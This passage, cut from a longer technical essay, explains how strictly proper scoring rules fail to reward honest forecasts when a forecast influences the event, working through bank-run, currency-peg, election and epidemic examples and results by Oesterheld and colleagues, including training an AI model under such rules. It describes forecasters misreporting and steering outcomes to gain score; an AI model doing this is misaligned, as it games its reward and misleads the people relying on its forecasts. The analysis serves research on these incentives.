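On the bridge, f′ is −0.5, so the sign of the gap flips. Like the economist, the forecaster reporting 60% scores 0.2 points more if the event occurs than if it doesn't, but she makes a jam more likely by announcing a lower number. She therefore lowers her report towards 50%, which moves the true chance further from 50%. At 57.5% the gap is −0.0375, which is −0.5 × 0.075, as the condition requires. Both forecasters are trying to make the event easier to predict, but the economist's forecasts are overconfident and the radio station's are underconfident.

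The effect is larger in Chan's election example, the "reversion" model. The candidate had a 90% chance of winning before publication, and the correct forecast is about 78%. A forecaster scored by the Brier rule does best by announcing about 70%, because that keeps supporters worried enough to vote, and the candidate then has an 83% chance of winning. Her expected score is −0.156, compared with −0.173 for the correct forecast.

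Chan's own calculations use three standard proper rules, the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical, and show the same two patterns. For an event that was already more likely than not, the best report is too high in the drift model and too low in the reversion model. But Chan compares these reports with the probability before publication. In the reversion model, an accurate forecast would also be below that probability, which accounts for part of the shortfall.

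The drift pattern might also account for some human overconfidence. If confidence makes success more likely and doubt makes failure more likely, the self-assessment with the best expected score is more extreme than the truth in both directions. This is a conjecture, and few people have their self-assessments graded by a proper scoring rule.

### Every strictly proper rule fails for some event

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule gives the correct forecast the best score however people respond. For any such rule and any probability p* strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response function for which p* is the only correct forecast but some other report scores higher. This function's sensitivity is below 1, so people damp the forecast's influence instead of amplifying it.

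The proof begins with a world in which the event's probability always equals the forecaster's report, f(p) = p, as in Bob's situation at the chasm. Every report p is then honest and has expected score G(p), so the forecaster looks for a report where G is high. Since G is strictly convex, it cannot reach its maximum at an interior point. If we take two points the same small distance to the left and right of p*, the average of G at those points is above G(p*), so G is higher than G(p*) at one or both of them. We call such a point p′.

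Next, tilt this world slightly so that p* is the only forecast that still comes true:

f(p) = p + ε(p* − p).

For a small positive ε, the resulting probability is always a little closer to p* than the forecast was, and the sensitivity is 1 − ε. The honest forecaster's expected score from reporting p* is still G(p*). Her expected score from reporting p′ is different, because p′ is now slightly wrong, but it changes continuously with ε. If ε is small enough, reporting p′ therefore still gives her a higher expected score than reporting p*.

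With the Brier rule, p* = 60%, p′ = 90% and ε = 0.1, a forecast of 90% makes the chance of the event 87%. Its expected score is −0.114, compared with −0.24 for 60%, the only correct forecast. The 90% forecast is off by three points, but it makes the event 27 points more likely than the correct forecast would have.

This weakens the precaution of asking a forecasting system only questions with a single, desirable fixed point, because a proper scoring rule alone gives the system no reason to report that fixed point. When there are several fixed points, the forecaster also prefers some to others, as the bank-run example will show.

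Machine-learning researchers had already found particular cases. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which gave the subject its name, includes a model of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Exactly one prediction remains the best choice after the coin has responded to it. Unless the prediction has no influence on the coin, a different prediction minimises expected loss when that influence is counted. Oesterheld and colleagues add that no strictly proper rule makes honest reporting optimal for every way the outcome can respond to the prediction.

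Chan's result for the drift model covers only linear responses and rules that treat the two outcomes alike. Within that family, the correct forecast does not maximize the expected score for any positive α and any starting probability except 0, ½ and 1. The expected score at the correct forecast has a slope of α times the forecaster's stake, which is zero only at 50%, so outside those three exceptions a slightly different forecast has a higher expected score.

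Chan also lets the principal audit the forecaster and fine her for misreporting, with an expected fine proportional to the square of the misreport. The fine never fully removes the incentive to misreport because, like the penalty for being wrong, it is negligible for small departures from the truth. If the expected fine equals the squared misreport, the economist with α = 0.4 lowers her report from 80% to 63.3%. If the fine is ten times larger, she reports 60.4%. Raising the fine further can bring her report as close to 60% as the principal likes.

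### Why honesty is almost never exactly optimal

Finding one awkward response function for each scoring rule does not show whether such functions are common. The condition for the best report mostly answers that question. If a correct forecast is also the best report, then the gap p − f(p) is zero, so f′(p) · g(p) must be zero too. At that point, the forecaster must therefore have either no influence on the outcome or no stake in it.

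Oesterheld and colleagues formalize this by supposing that the response function is drawn at random. They prove that, under some conditions on the draw, with probability one no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both correct and has the highest expected score. Some response functions do allow such a forecast, but the probability of drawing one is zero, just as a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 has probability zero of being exactly one half.

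For a yes/no event, the slope of G is zero at one point at most, because G is strictly convex. For the Brier rule, that point is 50%. The correct forecast can be 50% only if the random function equals exactly 50% at p = 50%, which has probability zero if no single value of the function has a positive probability.

The other possibility is that the function crosses the diagonal at a point where it is also flat. As p runs from 0 to 1, the point (f(p) − p, f′(p)) traces a curve in the plane, and an honest optimum of this kind requires that curve to pass exactly through the origin. A smooth random curve in the plane misses any single point chosen in advance.

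The randomly drawn functions must be smooth, meaning twice continuously differentiable, and the pair consisting of the function's height and slope at each p must have a bounded joint density, so no particular height or slope has positive probability. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian process restricted to curves that stay between 0 and 1. A Gaussian process is a standard model of a random smooth curve in which the heights at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution.

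The events most people want forecast may well not be like this. A forecast doesn't affect the weather, so the weather's response function is exactly flat. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that a forecast will have no effect assigns positive probability to a slope of zero. Honesty is optimal for such events, and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

People may also ignore a forecast until it becomes alarming. Suppose depositors ignore any forecast that puts the chance of a bank run below 50%, and the chance of a run is 10% when they do. A forecast of 10% is then correct, and small departures from it don't improve the expected score because they don't change the chance of a run. But if announcing 100% would cause enough panic to raise that chance to 95%, the announcement would have an expected Brier score of −0.05, which is better than the −0.09 for the correct forecast.

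Under the Brier rule, a forecaster whose correct forecast is 50% still does best by reporting it if the forecast has only a mild influence on the event. This is why Alice's most accurate belief about her promotion was also the one that matched her chances. But if each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of the event by 0.6 points, the forecaster does better by forecasting 100%. That raises the chance to 80% and gives her an expected score of −0.20 instead of −0.25.

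The theorem also doesn't cover forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. If announcing a 100% forecast makes the event certain, the forecast is correct and earns a perfect Brier score.

With three or more outcomes, honesty can be optimal in one more case. Suppose a correct forecast gives party A a 50% chance of winning an election, and parties B and C 25% each. Under the Brier rule, an honest forecaster gets the same score whether B or C wins. If her forecast only moves chances between those two, honest reporting is best as long as each point she shifts in the forecast shifts the real chances by less than half a point. Oesterheld and colleagues exclude such cases too, since a random response of the chances to the forecast would almost never be limited in this way.

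The theorem also does not establish how far the best report is from the honest one, or how much the forecaster gains by giving it. With α = 0.01, the economist's best report is 60.1% and the true chance is 60.001%, a difference too small to matter to readers. The gain can also be too small for a forecaster to notice unless she already knows how people will respond, as Oesterheld and colleagues assume she does. With α = 0.2, the best report beats the honest one by 0.0007 on average, while single scores vary by 0.1 or more. If she could only compare average scores, she would need roughly 240,000 forecasts of each kind to distinguish the difference clearly from chance, or about 5,500 with α = 0.4.

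### Could the principal remove the incentive?

Making the honest payoff the same for every probability would remove the forecaster's reason to prefer an easy event, but it would also remove her reason to be accurate. Every proper rule consists of the tangents to its curve G, and if G is a horizontal line, every tangent is that same line. All reports then earn the same amount, including a forecast of 5% for an event she thinks is nearly certain.

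The first step of the proof for a single fixed point shows that these two goals conflict: a rule that rewards honesty about the weather gives a forecaster with enough influence a reason to seek out particular probabilities. To reward honesty about the weather, G has to bend, and then some probabilities earn a higher expected score than others. Oesterheld and colleagues reject a related remedy, adding a penalty term that keeps the best report near the correct one, because the resulting rule would be improper even for events that the forecast can't affect. Paying for a whole batch of forecasts at once is different because the principal can then observe how often the event happens after a given forecast. A later section covers this case.

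The principal could instead cancel the forecaster's stake in the outcome at the correct forecast. The economist who reports 60% is 0.2 points better off if inflation is high, so deducting 0.2 points whenever inflation is high makes her indifferent to the outcome at that report. Her best report is then 60%, as long as α is below ½. But the principal would have to know the correct forecast to set the deduction, and would then not need the economist.

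A principal who knows only the strength of the influence can still work backwards from the report to the true chance. Rearranging the Brier condition gives f(p) = p − f′(p)(p − ½). If the economist reports 80% and the principal knows that α is 0.4, the true chance is 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.3, or 68%. This method requires the economist to have found her best report exactly, and it fails when she reports 100%, because any α from 4/9 to 1 leads her to that report. The correction also works only if the principal keeps it private. If the principal publishes 68% in place of 80%, people will respond to the new figure, and the chance of high inflation will be 63.2%.

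## How far do the reports stray, and toward what?

The forecaster in the bank example can choose among three correct forecasts of a run, 10%, 60% and 90%. Depositors would much rather see 10% come true, but their wishes don't affect her pay. Her best-paid report can therefore be wrong, and it can also steer the bank towards an outcome that nobody wants.

### Which correct forecast earns the most

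A correct forecast p has an expected score of G(p), the honest payoff. G is strictly convex under every strictly proper rule, so the best-scoring of several correct forecasts is always the lowest or the highest probability. Under the Brier rule, the bank's correct forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% have expected scores of −0.09, −0.24 and −0.09. No strictly proper rule would make 60% the best of the three.

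Treutlein, Hudson and colleagues prove this in two steps in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the blog post that grew into the 2023 paper. A forecaster who correctly reports 60% under the Brier rule scores 0.2 points more if the run happens than if it doesn't. If the run were 90% likely and she still reported 60%, her expected score would rise from −0.24 to −0.18. Changing her report to 90%, which would then be correct, would raise it further to −0.09. The same steps work for any correct forecast above 60%. If she had started from a forecast at which she gained from the run *not* happening, they would work for every correct forecast below it.

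Oesterheld and colleagues extend the result to events with more than two outcomes, where a correct forecast that is an average of other correct forecasts never scores highest. Suppose voters follow a forecast for a three-party election so closely that any of three forecasts would be correct if published: 80–10–10, 10–80–10 and 45–45–10. The third is the average of the first two, so at least one of those two always scores higher than it does.

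Under a rule that treats the two outcomes of a yes/no event alike, such as the Brier or log rule, the correct forecast with the highest expected score is the one farthest from 50%. If 30% and 60% would each be correct if reported, the forecaster would choose 30%. She would be indifferent between reporting 10% and reporting 90%, because the event is equally predictable in both cases.

Other strictly proper rules give her a preference for one outcome. Healy's rule adds a bonus if the event happens, so she always prefers the event to be more likely. Moving the bonus to the other outcome reverses that preference. A weather forecaster would report the same numbers under either version, but a bank regulator's choice between them would determine whether the forecaster gains from a run.

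### The bank run, scored

Nothing restricts the forecaster to correct forecasts. Once she considers every number she could publish, the tie between 10% and 90% breaks.

| Published forecast of a run | Probability of a run | Expected score, Brier rule | Expected score, log rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | −0.081 | minus infinity |
| 5% | 8.5% | −0.079 | −0.302 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.090 | −0.325 |
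| 60% | 60% | −0.240 | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.090 | −0.325 |
| 97% | 93.6% | −0.061 | −0.252 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 | minus infinity |

Under the Brier rule, the forecaster does best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes one 94.6% likely and gives her an expected score of −0.054. The best forecast that leaves the bank likely to survive is about 3%, and it scores only −0.078. She scores better by announcing a run because the outcome is then slightly more predictable. The bank has a 5.4% chance of surviving that announcement, whereas the chance of a run stays at about 8% however reassuring her forecast.

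This choice depends on a small detail of how depositors behave. If the highest correct forecast had been 85% instead of 90%, with the rest of the formula unchanged, a forecast of certain ruin would have left the bank an 8.1% chance of surviving. The forecaster would then have done better by publishing a forecast of about 2%, and the bank would probably have survived.

The log rule makes it too risky to claim certainty, so she reports about 97%, and a run is then about 94% likely. Her report is closer to the truth than under the Brier rule, but the bank is almost as likely to fail.

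The regulator could add a one-point bonus for the bank's survival, which leaves the Brier rule strictly proper. The forecaster's best report would then be about 2%, and the chance of a run would be 8.1%. She would still understate the risk by about six percentage points, but depositors would welcome an error in that direction. This remedy requires the regulator to know in advance which outcome to reward for each question.

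### A limit on the inaccuracy

When the best report p lies strictly between 0% and 100%, it satisfies p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p)/g′(p), which gives the size of its inaccuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues use the same calculation to derive a limit on the inaccuracy that also covers reports of 0% and 100%.

Take the best-paid report p and imagine moving it a tiny step towards the resulting probability f(p). The forecaster can always do this, even from 0% or 100%. Per unit of movement, the step improves her score by the curvature g′(p) times the gap between p and f(p), because her report becomes more accurate. It also changes the probability of the event by at most L per unit, and so changes her score by at most L times the size of her stake, |g(p)|. Since p is already the best report, the step cannot raise her score overall. The gain from accuracy is therefore no larger than the greatest possible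 loss from the change in the event:

|p − f(p)| ≤ L · |g(p)|/g′(p).

For the Brier rule, |g(p)|/g′(p) equals |p − ½|, which is at most ½, so the inaccuracy is at most L/2. For the log rule, the ratio is p(1 − p)|ln(p/(1 − p))|. It peaks at about 0.224, for reports near 18% and 82%, so the inaccuracy is at most about 0.22L. Oesterheld and colleagues give this limit as 0.316L because they measure the distance between pairs of probabilities, one for "yes" and one for "no".

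A reader who sees the report can use the sharper limit, which depends on p. Suppose the economist reports an 80% chance of high inflation under the Brier rule, and the reader is confident that L is at most 0.4. The true chance is then within 12 percentage points of the report, between 68% and 92%. Under the log rule it would be within 9 points. Reports close to 50% are the most reliable under the Brier rule, because the forecaster's score is then almost the same whether or not the event happens.

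The log rule also keeps reports near certainty accurate, at least in percentage points. With L at 0.4, a log-scored report of 99% is off by at most 1.8 points, while a Brier-scored report of 100% can be off by 20. But 1.8 points can matter a great deal when the event is nearly certain. Suppose the correct forecast is 96%, and each point in the forecast moves the chance by 0.4 points. A log-scored forecaster does best by reporting 99%, which makes the chance 97.2%. The chance that the event doesn't happen is then 2.8%, nearly three times the 1% her report implies. An insurer who used her report to price a policy against the event not happening would charge about a third of the expected payout.

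Oesterheld and colleagues also measure distance in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On that scale, errors under the log rule remain large for events close to impossible or certain. Under the Brier rule the error can be infinite, because the forecaster often does best by reporting 0% or 100% for an event that is still uncertain.

### How far from the correct forecast?

The inaccuracy p − f(p) compares the report with the probability it produces. A different question is how far the report is from the correct forecast that the forecaster could have published instead. If L is below 1, there is exactly one correct forecast, p*, and the two distances are related. The probability f(p) can be at most L times as far from p* as the report is. The inaccuracy therefore has to cover at least the remaining share, 1 − L, of the distance from p to p*, which gives

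|p − p*| ≤ |p − f(p)|/(1 − L).

The report is at most L/(2(1 − L)) from the correct forecast under the Brier rule, and at most about 0.22L/(1 − L) under the log rule. The table shows these limits in percentage points.

| Sensitivity L | Inaccuracy, Brier | Distance to correct forecast, Brier | Inaccuracy, log | Distance to correct forecast, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
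| 0.25 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 11.2 | 22.4 |
| 0.75 | 37.5 | 150 | 16.8 | 67.2 |

A limit of 150 percentage points rules nothing out, since two probabilities can differ by at most 100. For the Brier rule, the formula gives no useful limit once L reaches two thirds.

*Performative Prediction*, an older paper, contains a theorem that bounds the distance between the best-scoring machine-learning model and any stable one, the counterpart of a correct forecast. The bound is 2L_zL/γ, where L_z is the most the loss can change per unit change in the outcome and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. For a yes/no event under the Brier rule, L_z is 1 and γ is 2, so the distance is at most L. This bound is tighter than Oesterheld and colleagues' limit when L is above ½, and it holds even when there are several correct forecasts.

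The older theorem gives no bound for the log rule, because the difference between the two possible losses grows without limit as the report approaches certainty, making L_z infinite. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) notes that in machine learning generally, L_z is often large enough to make the bound vacuous. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the stake with the curvature at each report separately. Under the log rule, both grow near certainty, but the curvature grows faster.

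### Nearly accurate and far from correct

A small inaccuracy does not imply that the report is near the correct forecast. Suppose a government has pegged its currency to the dollar, and traders decide whether to attack the peg after reading a forecast of its survival. For a forecast p of up to 80%, the chance that the peg survives is

f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p.

For any higher forecast, the chance of survival stays at 80%. The only correct forecast is 80%, which earns an expected Brier score of −0.16. If the forecaster announces 0%, traders attack and the chance of survival falls to 2.4%. Her expected score is then −0.024, the highest she can get.

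Her inaccuracy is 2.4 points, but her forecast is 80 points from the correct one. Someone who checked her record on many such pegs would find that about one in 42 she declared doomed survived, and would probably admire her judgement. Most of the pegs might have survived without her forecasts, or with correct ones.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper rule, some response function puts the best-scoring report almost 100 points from the only correct forecast. Under any such rule, honest forecasts near at least one end of the scale score higher on average than honest forecasts in the middle. Suppose that end is 0%, the only correct forecast is close to 100%, and the event's probability follows the forecast almost exactly everywhere below that. A report near 0% is then almost correct and scores higher on average than any report far above it. The distance between the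 best report and the correct forecast can be made as close to 100 points as one likes by bringing the probability's sensitivity to the forecast close enough to 1.

The correct forecast can even be the worst report. When the correct forecast is 50% and each point added to the forecast raises the event's probability by more than half a point, every other report has a better expected Brier score. *Outside the Echo Chamber* describes the same reversal for trained models. In its example, the only stable model has the highest expected loss once the model's influence exceeds a threshold.

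### Simulated forecasts of yes/no events

The limits describe the worst case for a given sensitivity. To see how large the errors might be more generally, Oesterheld and colleagues computed best-paid reports for many simple response functions. For yes/no events they used the same straight-line form as the economist's,

f(p) = p* + α(p − p*),

and varied the correct forecast p* from 0% to 100% and the influence α from 0 to 1.

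They found that the limits on inaccuracy and on distance are exact for α up to ½ under both the Brier and the log rule, meaning that for each such α there is a correct forecast for which the best report strays as far as the limits allow. For the Brier rule, these worst cases can be calculated directly. The table shows them for correct forecasts of 50% or more, and the cases below 50% are mirror images.

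| Influence α | Correct forecast | Best report | Resulting probability | Inaccuracy | Distance to correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.4% | 100% | 95% | 5 points | 5.6 points |
| 0.25 | 83.3% | 100% | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 16.7 points |
| 0.4 | 66.7% | 100% | 80% | 20 points | 33.3 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 75% | 25 points | 50 points |
| 0.75 | 50% | 100% | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 50 points |
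| 0.9 | 50% | 100% | 95% | 5 points | 50 points |

Once the influence exceeds ½, the inaccuracy falls as the influence rises, because the event follows the forecast more closely and the forecaster cannot report more than 100%. Forecasters with influences of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same maximum error, five percentage points. When their errors are that large, the first has barely changed the event's probability, while the second has turned an even chance into a near-certainty. A reader therefore cannot tell from a forecaster's accuracy how much she has changed the probability.

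The size of the error depends as much on the correct forecast, p*, as on the influence, α. With α = 0.1, a forecaster whose correct forecast is 60% is off by only about one point, and the largest errors occur for events that were already quite likely. With α = 0.9, the largest errors occur when the correct forecast is near 50%, and errors almost vanish for events that were already quite likely. The average inaccuracy under the Brier rule, weighting every combination of α and p* equally, is 6.25 points. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude from the simulations that errors of more than 5 to 10% are common in this setting.

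They left out negative values of α, where a higher forecast makes the event less likely, as in the bridge example. The errors there are no larger. For straight-line responses, the Brier condition gives an inaccuracy of at most about 6.7 points when the slope is negative, compared with 25 points when it is positive. The error is smaller because the bridge forecaster moves her report towards 50%, where she has little stake in the event.

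### Simulated forecasts with five outcomes

For events with five outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues drew 1,000 response functions at random. Each function consisted of five random probability distributions, one for each outcome that the forecaster might declare certain. For any other forecast, the outcome probabilities were an average of the five distributions, weighted by her report. For each function, they searched for the report with the best expected Brier score. They stopped 52 searches that took longer than two minutes, which left 948 functions.

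The average inaccuracy, measured as a distance between lists of five probabilities, was 0.100, which is equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Inaccuracy was below 0.042 in a quarter of the cases and above 0.138 in a quarter. The average distance to the correct forecast was 0.152, equivalent to moving about 11 points.

Here the limit based on sensitivity alone exceeded the actual inaccuracy by 0.404 on average, so it was about five times too high. The sharper limit, which also uses the report, exceeded the actual inaccuracy by only 0.064. A reader could apply the sharper limit only after seeing the report, and would still need to know the sensitivity.

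Sensitivity was a weak predictor of the error in any one case, with a correlation of only 0.31 with the inaccuracy. The inaccuracy correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.41, with how far the correct forecast was from giving all five outcomes equal chances. As in the yes/no case, a forecaster has more reason to misreport when some outcomes are already more likely than others.

Inaccuracy and distance to the correct forecast had a correlation of 0.958 in these simulations. A report can be nearly accurate but far from correct, as in the currency peg case, only when the probability follows the forecast almost one for one. The average limits imply that the probability's average sensitivity to the forecast was only about 0.56 here.

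The randomly drawn worlds were also rather unusual in that forecasts had no systematic tendency to come true or to defeat themselves. The five distributions were independent, so declaring a party certain to win was as likely to help one of its rivals as the party itself. A forecast of a bank run, by contrast, tends to come true. A simulation with self-fulfilling responses might give larger distances to the correct forecast, and perhaps smaller inaccuracies.

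Oesterheld and colleagues call these toy models and offer the results as an initial estimate. The forecast's influence is an input to the simulations, so the results do not show how wrong any actual forecaster would be. For yes/no events, the straight-line response also keeps the best Brier report on the same side of 50% as the correct forecast, and therefore within 50 points of it. In the bank and currency peg examples, the response has bends, and the forecaster may cross to the other side of 50%.

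### When no forecast is correct

All the simulated responses were continuous, so each had at least one correct forecast. In the Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues, no forecast is correct, because the authorities act only on a forecast above 50%. The sensitivity is infinite at the jump at 50%, so none of the limits applies. A forecaster scored by the Brier rule still does best by reporting exactly 50%. The authorities then do nothing, infections are certain, and she scores −0.25. If she reports 50.1%, the authorities prevent the infections and she scores −0.251.

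She is indifferent because the threshold is 50%. If the authorities instead acted only on a forecast above 70%, she would do best by announcing exactly 70%, the highest forecast that does not make them act. Many infections would then be certain, and she would score −0.09. If she announced 71%, the authorities would prevent the infections, and her score would fall to −0.504 because she would have given a 71% chance to something that did not happen.

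If the threshold is 30%, the incentive reverses. The forecaster announces a number just above 30%, the authorities act and prevent the epidemic, and she loses only about 0.09 points. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster who knows how the authorities will react therefore allows the epidemic if their threshold is above 50% and prevents it if the threshold is below 50%.

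## Can a better scoring rule restore honesty?

The limit on a forecaster's inaccuracy is L · |g(p)|/g′(p). The principal cannot change the sensitivity L, but the ratio of the stake |g(p)| to the strictness g′(p) depends on the scoring rule. For yes/no events, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the principal can make this ratio as small as they like at every report by choosing a different strictly proper rule. Such rules are hard to use in practice, and no strictly proper rule can do the same for events with three or more outcomes.

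### The exponential rule

Suppose the principal wants the ratio to equal 1/K at every report, for some large number K. Then g′(p) = K · g(p), so the stake has to grow in proportion to its own size, and the function that does this is the exponential. Taking g(p) = e^{Kp} gives the honest payoff

G(p) = e^{Kp}/K,

which is strictly convex and therefore defines a strictly proper rule. Its payments are

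S(p, 1) = e^{Kp}(1/K + 1 − p), S(p, 0) = e^{Kp}(1/K − p).

The general condition for the best report was p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p)/g′(p). With the exponential rule it becomes

p − f(p) = f′(p)/K.

The error is now at most L/K, including for reports of 0% and 100%. A principal who tolerates an error of ε therefore needs K = L/ε.

This K differs from the one in the published proof. Oesterheld and colleagues measure the error on the pair of probabilities (p, 1 − p), which makes it √2 times the error in p alone, so their bound requires K = √2 · L/ε. The proof sets K = L/(√2 · ε), which is half as large and allows an error of 2ε. The theorem still holds because the principal can choose a larger K.

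The economist with α = 0.4, whose correct inflation forecast is 60%, was off by 12 points under the Brier rule. Under the exponential rule with K = 10, she reports 66.7%, which makes the actual chance 62.7%, so her error falls to 4 points.

The exponential rule improves the worst case but makes some reports less accurate. The Brier ratio is |p − ½|, which is below 1/10 for any report within ten points of 50%. The radio station's forecaster was off by 3.75 points under the Brier rule. Under the exponential rule with K = 10, she announces a 56.7% chance of a jam while the real chance is 61.7%, so she is off by 5 points.

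If L is below 1, the same rule also keeps the report within L/(K(1 − L)) of the correct forecast. The table gives both limits in percentage points for L = 0.5. Its last column shows how many times more expected score a forecaster loses from a small misreport if they believe the chance is 75% rather than 25%.

| Rule | Largest inaccuracy | Largest distance to correct forecast | Cost of a misreport at 75% relative to 25% |
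|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 25 | 50 | 1 |
| Log | 11.2 | 22.4 | 1 |
| Exponential, K = 10 | 5 | 10 | 148 |
| Exponential, K = 20 | 2.5 | 5 | 22,000 |
| Exponential, K = 50 | 1 | 2 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ |

### What the accuracy costs

The last column follows from the divergence. Under the exponential rule, a forecaster who believes q and reports q + x loses on average

e^{Kq} · (1/K − e^{Kx}/K + x · e^{Kx}).

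For a given misreport x, the bracketed term is the same at every q, so the loss grows as e^{Kq}. It increases by a factor of e^{K/2} as q rises from 25% to 75%.

Suppose the principal can afford a gap of $10,000 between the highest and lowest possible payments. The next table shows how much a forecaster loses on average if she overstates the probability by ten percentage points.

| True probability | Quadratic rule | Exponential, K = 10 | Exponential, K = 50 |
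|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 | $0.12 | less than a cent |
| 25% | $100 | $0.55 | less than a cent |
| 50% | $100 | $6.74 | less than a cent |
| 75% | $100 | $82.08 | $0.44 |
| 90% | $100 | $367.88 | $801 |

With K = 10, a forecaster who believes the chance is 25% gives up 55 cents by claiming 35%. She might do that to avoid an hour of research. Oesterheld and colleagues say it is unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars for predictions near two thirds and a few cents for those near one half.

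The exponential rule's weak incentives at the low end also let other interests distort the forecaster's report. Suppose the correct forecast for an event is 25%, and the event's chance rises by 0.2 points for each point in the forecast. Under the exponential rule with K = 10, she reports 27.5%, and the chance is 25.5%. If a friend promises her $70 if the event happens, she reports 37%, and the chance is 27.4%, so her error grows from 2 points to almost 10. Under the quadratic rule with the same budget, the promise moves her report by about a tenth of a point. The same thing happens if the principal adds a $70 bonus for one of the outcomes, although the rule is still strictly proper. The exponential rule protects against the stake that its own payments create only if the forecaster has no other stake in the outcome.

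A related problem arises when training an AI model with this rule, because each training step adjusts the model's report in proportion to g′(p) times the gap between the outcome and the report. With K = 10, the same gap produces an adjustment 148 times larger at a report of 75% than at 25%, and 22,000 times larger near 100% than near 0%. If the developer makes the training steps small enough for reports near 100%, the model will hardly learn anything near 0%. Oesterheld and colleagues expect that such a model might be much worse at predicting probabilities near one half than near two thirds.

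### Whether another rule could avoid the uneven stakes

The exponential rule is more lopsided than it has to be. A symmetric alternative uses the curve

G(p) = e^{K(p − ½)} + e^{−K(p − ½)},

which is lowest at 50% and rises steeply towards both ends. Its ratio of stake to strictness is also below 1/K everywhere, so the same limit of L/K applies. With K = 10, a small misreport costs about 6 times more at 75% than at 50%, and equally much at 25% and 75%. For an error of one point the stakes are still extremely uneven: with K = 50, the factor between 50% and 75% is about 134,000.

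Some unevenness of this kind is unavoidable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a proper rule keeps the error below ε for every response function of sensitivity L, its penalty for a misreport must vary across the scale by a factor that grows exponentially in 1/ε.

Their argument uses response functions like the bridge's, in which the chance of the event falls by L points for each point in the forecast. They can place the correct forecast almost anywhere on the scale, and they assume the best report is always within δ = ε/(1 + L) of it. If the forecaster instead reported a number 2δ lower, the chance of the event would rise by 2Lδ. If she has a positive stake in the event, she gains from this increase. To deter her from the lower report, the stake has to be larger at the best report than at the lower one, by at least a fraction 2L/(L + 3). Since the correct forecast can be almost anywhere,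 this holds all the way up the scale, so the stake has to grow at least exponentially with the forecast. With L = 0.5 and a tolerated error of one point, it has to grow by at least 29% every 2.7 points. The mirror image of the argument applies where the stake is negative.

The factor they prove is much smaller than the exponential rule's. For L = 0.5 and probabilities between 25% and 75%, their formula gives a factor below 1 unless the tolerated error is under about 0.7 points. A factor below 1 is uninformative because the highest cost is never less than the lowest. At a tolerated error of a tenth of a point, the formula guarantees a factor of at least about 650 million. The ratios of 148 and 7.2 × 10¹⁰ are therefore specific to the exponential rule, and the symmetric rule achieves the same accuracy with smaller ones. But every rule becomes unusable when the tolerated error is very small.

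### A motive to steer

An exponential rule makes reports nearly accurate, but the forecaster is still better off if the event happens, because her stake, e^{Kp}, is positive at every report. She will use whatever influence she has to make the event more likely.

As with the bonus in Healy's rule, the principal decides which way this motive points, here by choosing which outcome to call "the event".

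In the bank example, 10%, 60% and 90% were all correct forecasts of a run. Suppose the regulator uses the exponential rule with K = 10.

| Outcome that the regulator calls "the event" | Published forecast of a run | Probability of a run | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank suffers a run | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 points |
| The bank avoids a run | 6.3% | 8.8% | 2.5 points |

Depositors get a fairly accurate forecast in both cases, but in the first it probably ruins the bank. The forecaster's motive is also strong. If "run" is the event, the correct forecast of 90% has an expected payment about 3,000 times larger than the correct forecast of 10%. Under the symmetric rule the regulator has no such choice, and the forecaster prefers whichever extreme she can reach. In this example that is a run, as it was under the Brier rule.

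A regulator can easily say which outcome is better for a bank. But in an election, any exponential rule gives the forecaster a reason to help one side, and whoever sets the payment chooses which side.

The choice of which outcome to call the event matters even when there is only one correct forecast, which in the currency example is an 80% chance that the peg survives. If the principal makes "the peg survives" the event, the forecaster announces exactly 80%. If the principal makes "the peg collapses" the event, with K = 10, she announces a 0% chance of survival, as she did under the Brier rule, which is 80 points too low. To bring her within five points of the correct forecast, the principal would need K to be about 650. The penalty for a small misreport would then be around 10¹⁴⁰ times larger at one end of the 25–75% range than at the other.

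### Three or more outcomes

A forecast for a three-party election consists of three probabilities that add up to 100%, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty that one party will win. The honest payoff G is the height above each point, and a contour joins forecasts with the same G. In a yes/no forecast, the possible reports form a line, and a strictly convex G has the same value at no more than two points. In the triangle, the contours are curves, so the forecaster can move her report along one without changing G.

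Suppose the correct forecast is 50% for party A and 25% each for B and C. Each point that the forecaster moves from C to B raises A's real chance by 0.4 points and lowers B's and C's equally, perhaps because some supporters of both smaller parties dislike seeing B ahead. Her expected Brier score is highest when she announces 52.3% for A, 29.5% for B and 18.2% for C. The real chances are then 52.3%, 23.9% and 23.9%, so her forecast is right for A but off by 5.7 points for each of the others. She accepts this error because a larger lead for A makes the election more predictable, and her expected score rises from −0.625 to −0.619.

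For a yes/no event, the principal could shrink such an error by making the rule steeper, but that doesn't work here. The forecaster's stake points uphill on G, and its size is the steepness of G. Her penalty for an error along the contour depends on G's curvature in that direction, which equals the steepness of G times how sharply the contour bends. If the principal makes G steeper without changing the shape of its contours, the stake and the sideways penalty grow by the same factor. Their ratio, which is the radius of the circle that best fits the contour at that point, stays the same.

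A contour that encloses a large part of the triangle cannot bend sharply everywhere, which limits what the principal can gain by choosing a rule whose contours bend more sharply. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this by drawing a circle around the centre of the triangle, with a radius half the distance from the centre to the sides, and finding the point on it where G is highest. The contour through this point encloses the circle and touches it there, so at that point it cannot bend more sharply than the circle.

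They then follow a short stretch of that contour, starting from the touching point, and construct a response function that makes moving along it pay:

1. The correct forecast lies slightly downhill of the touching point.
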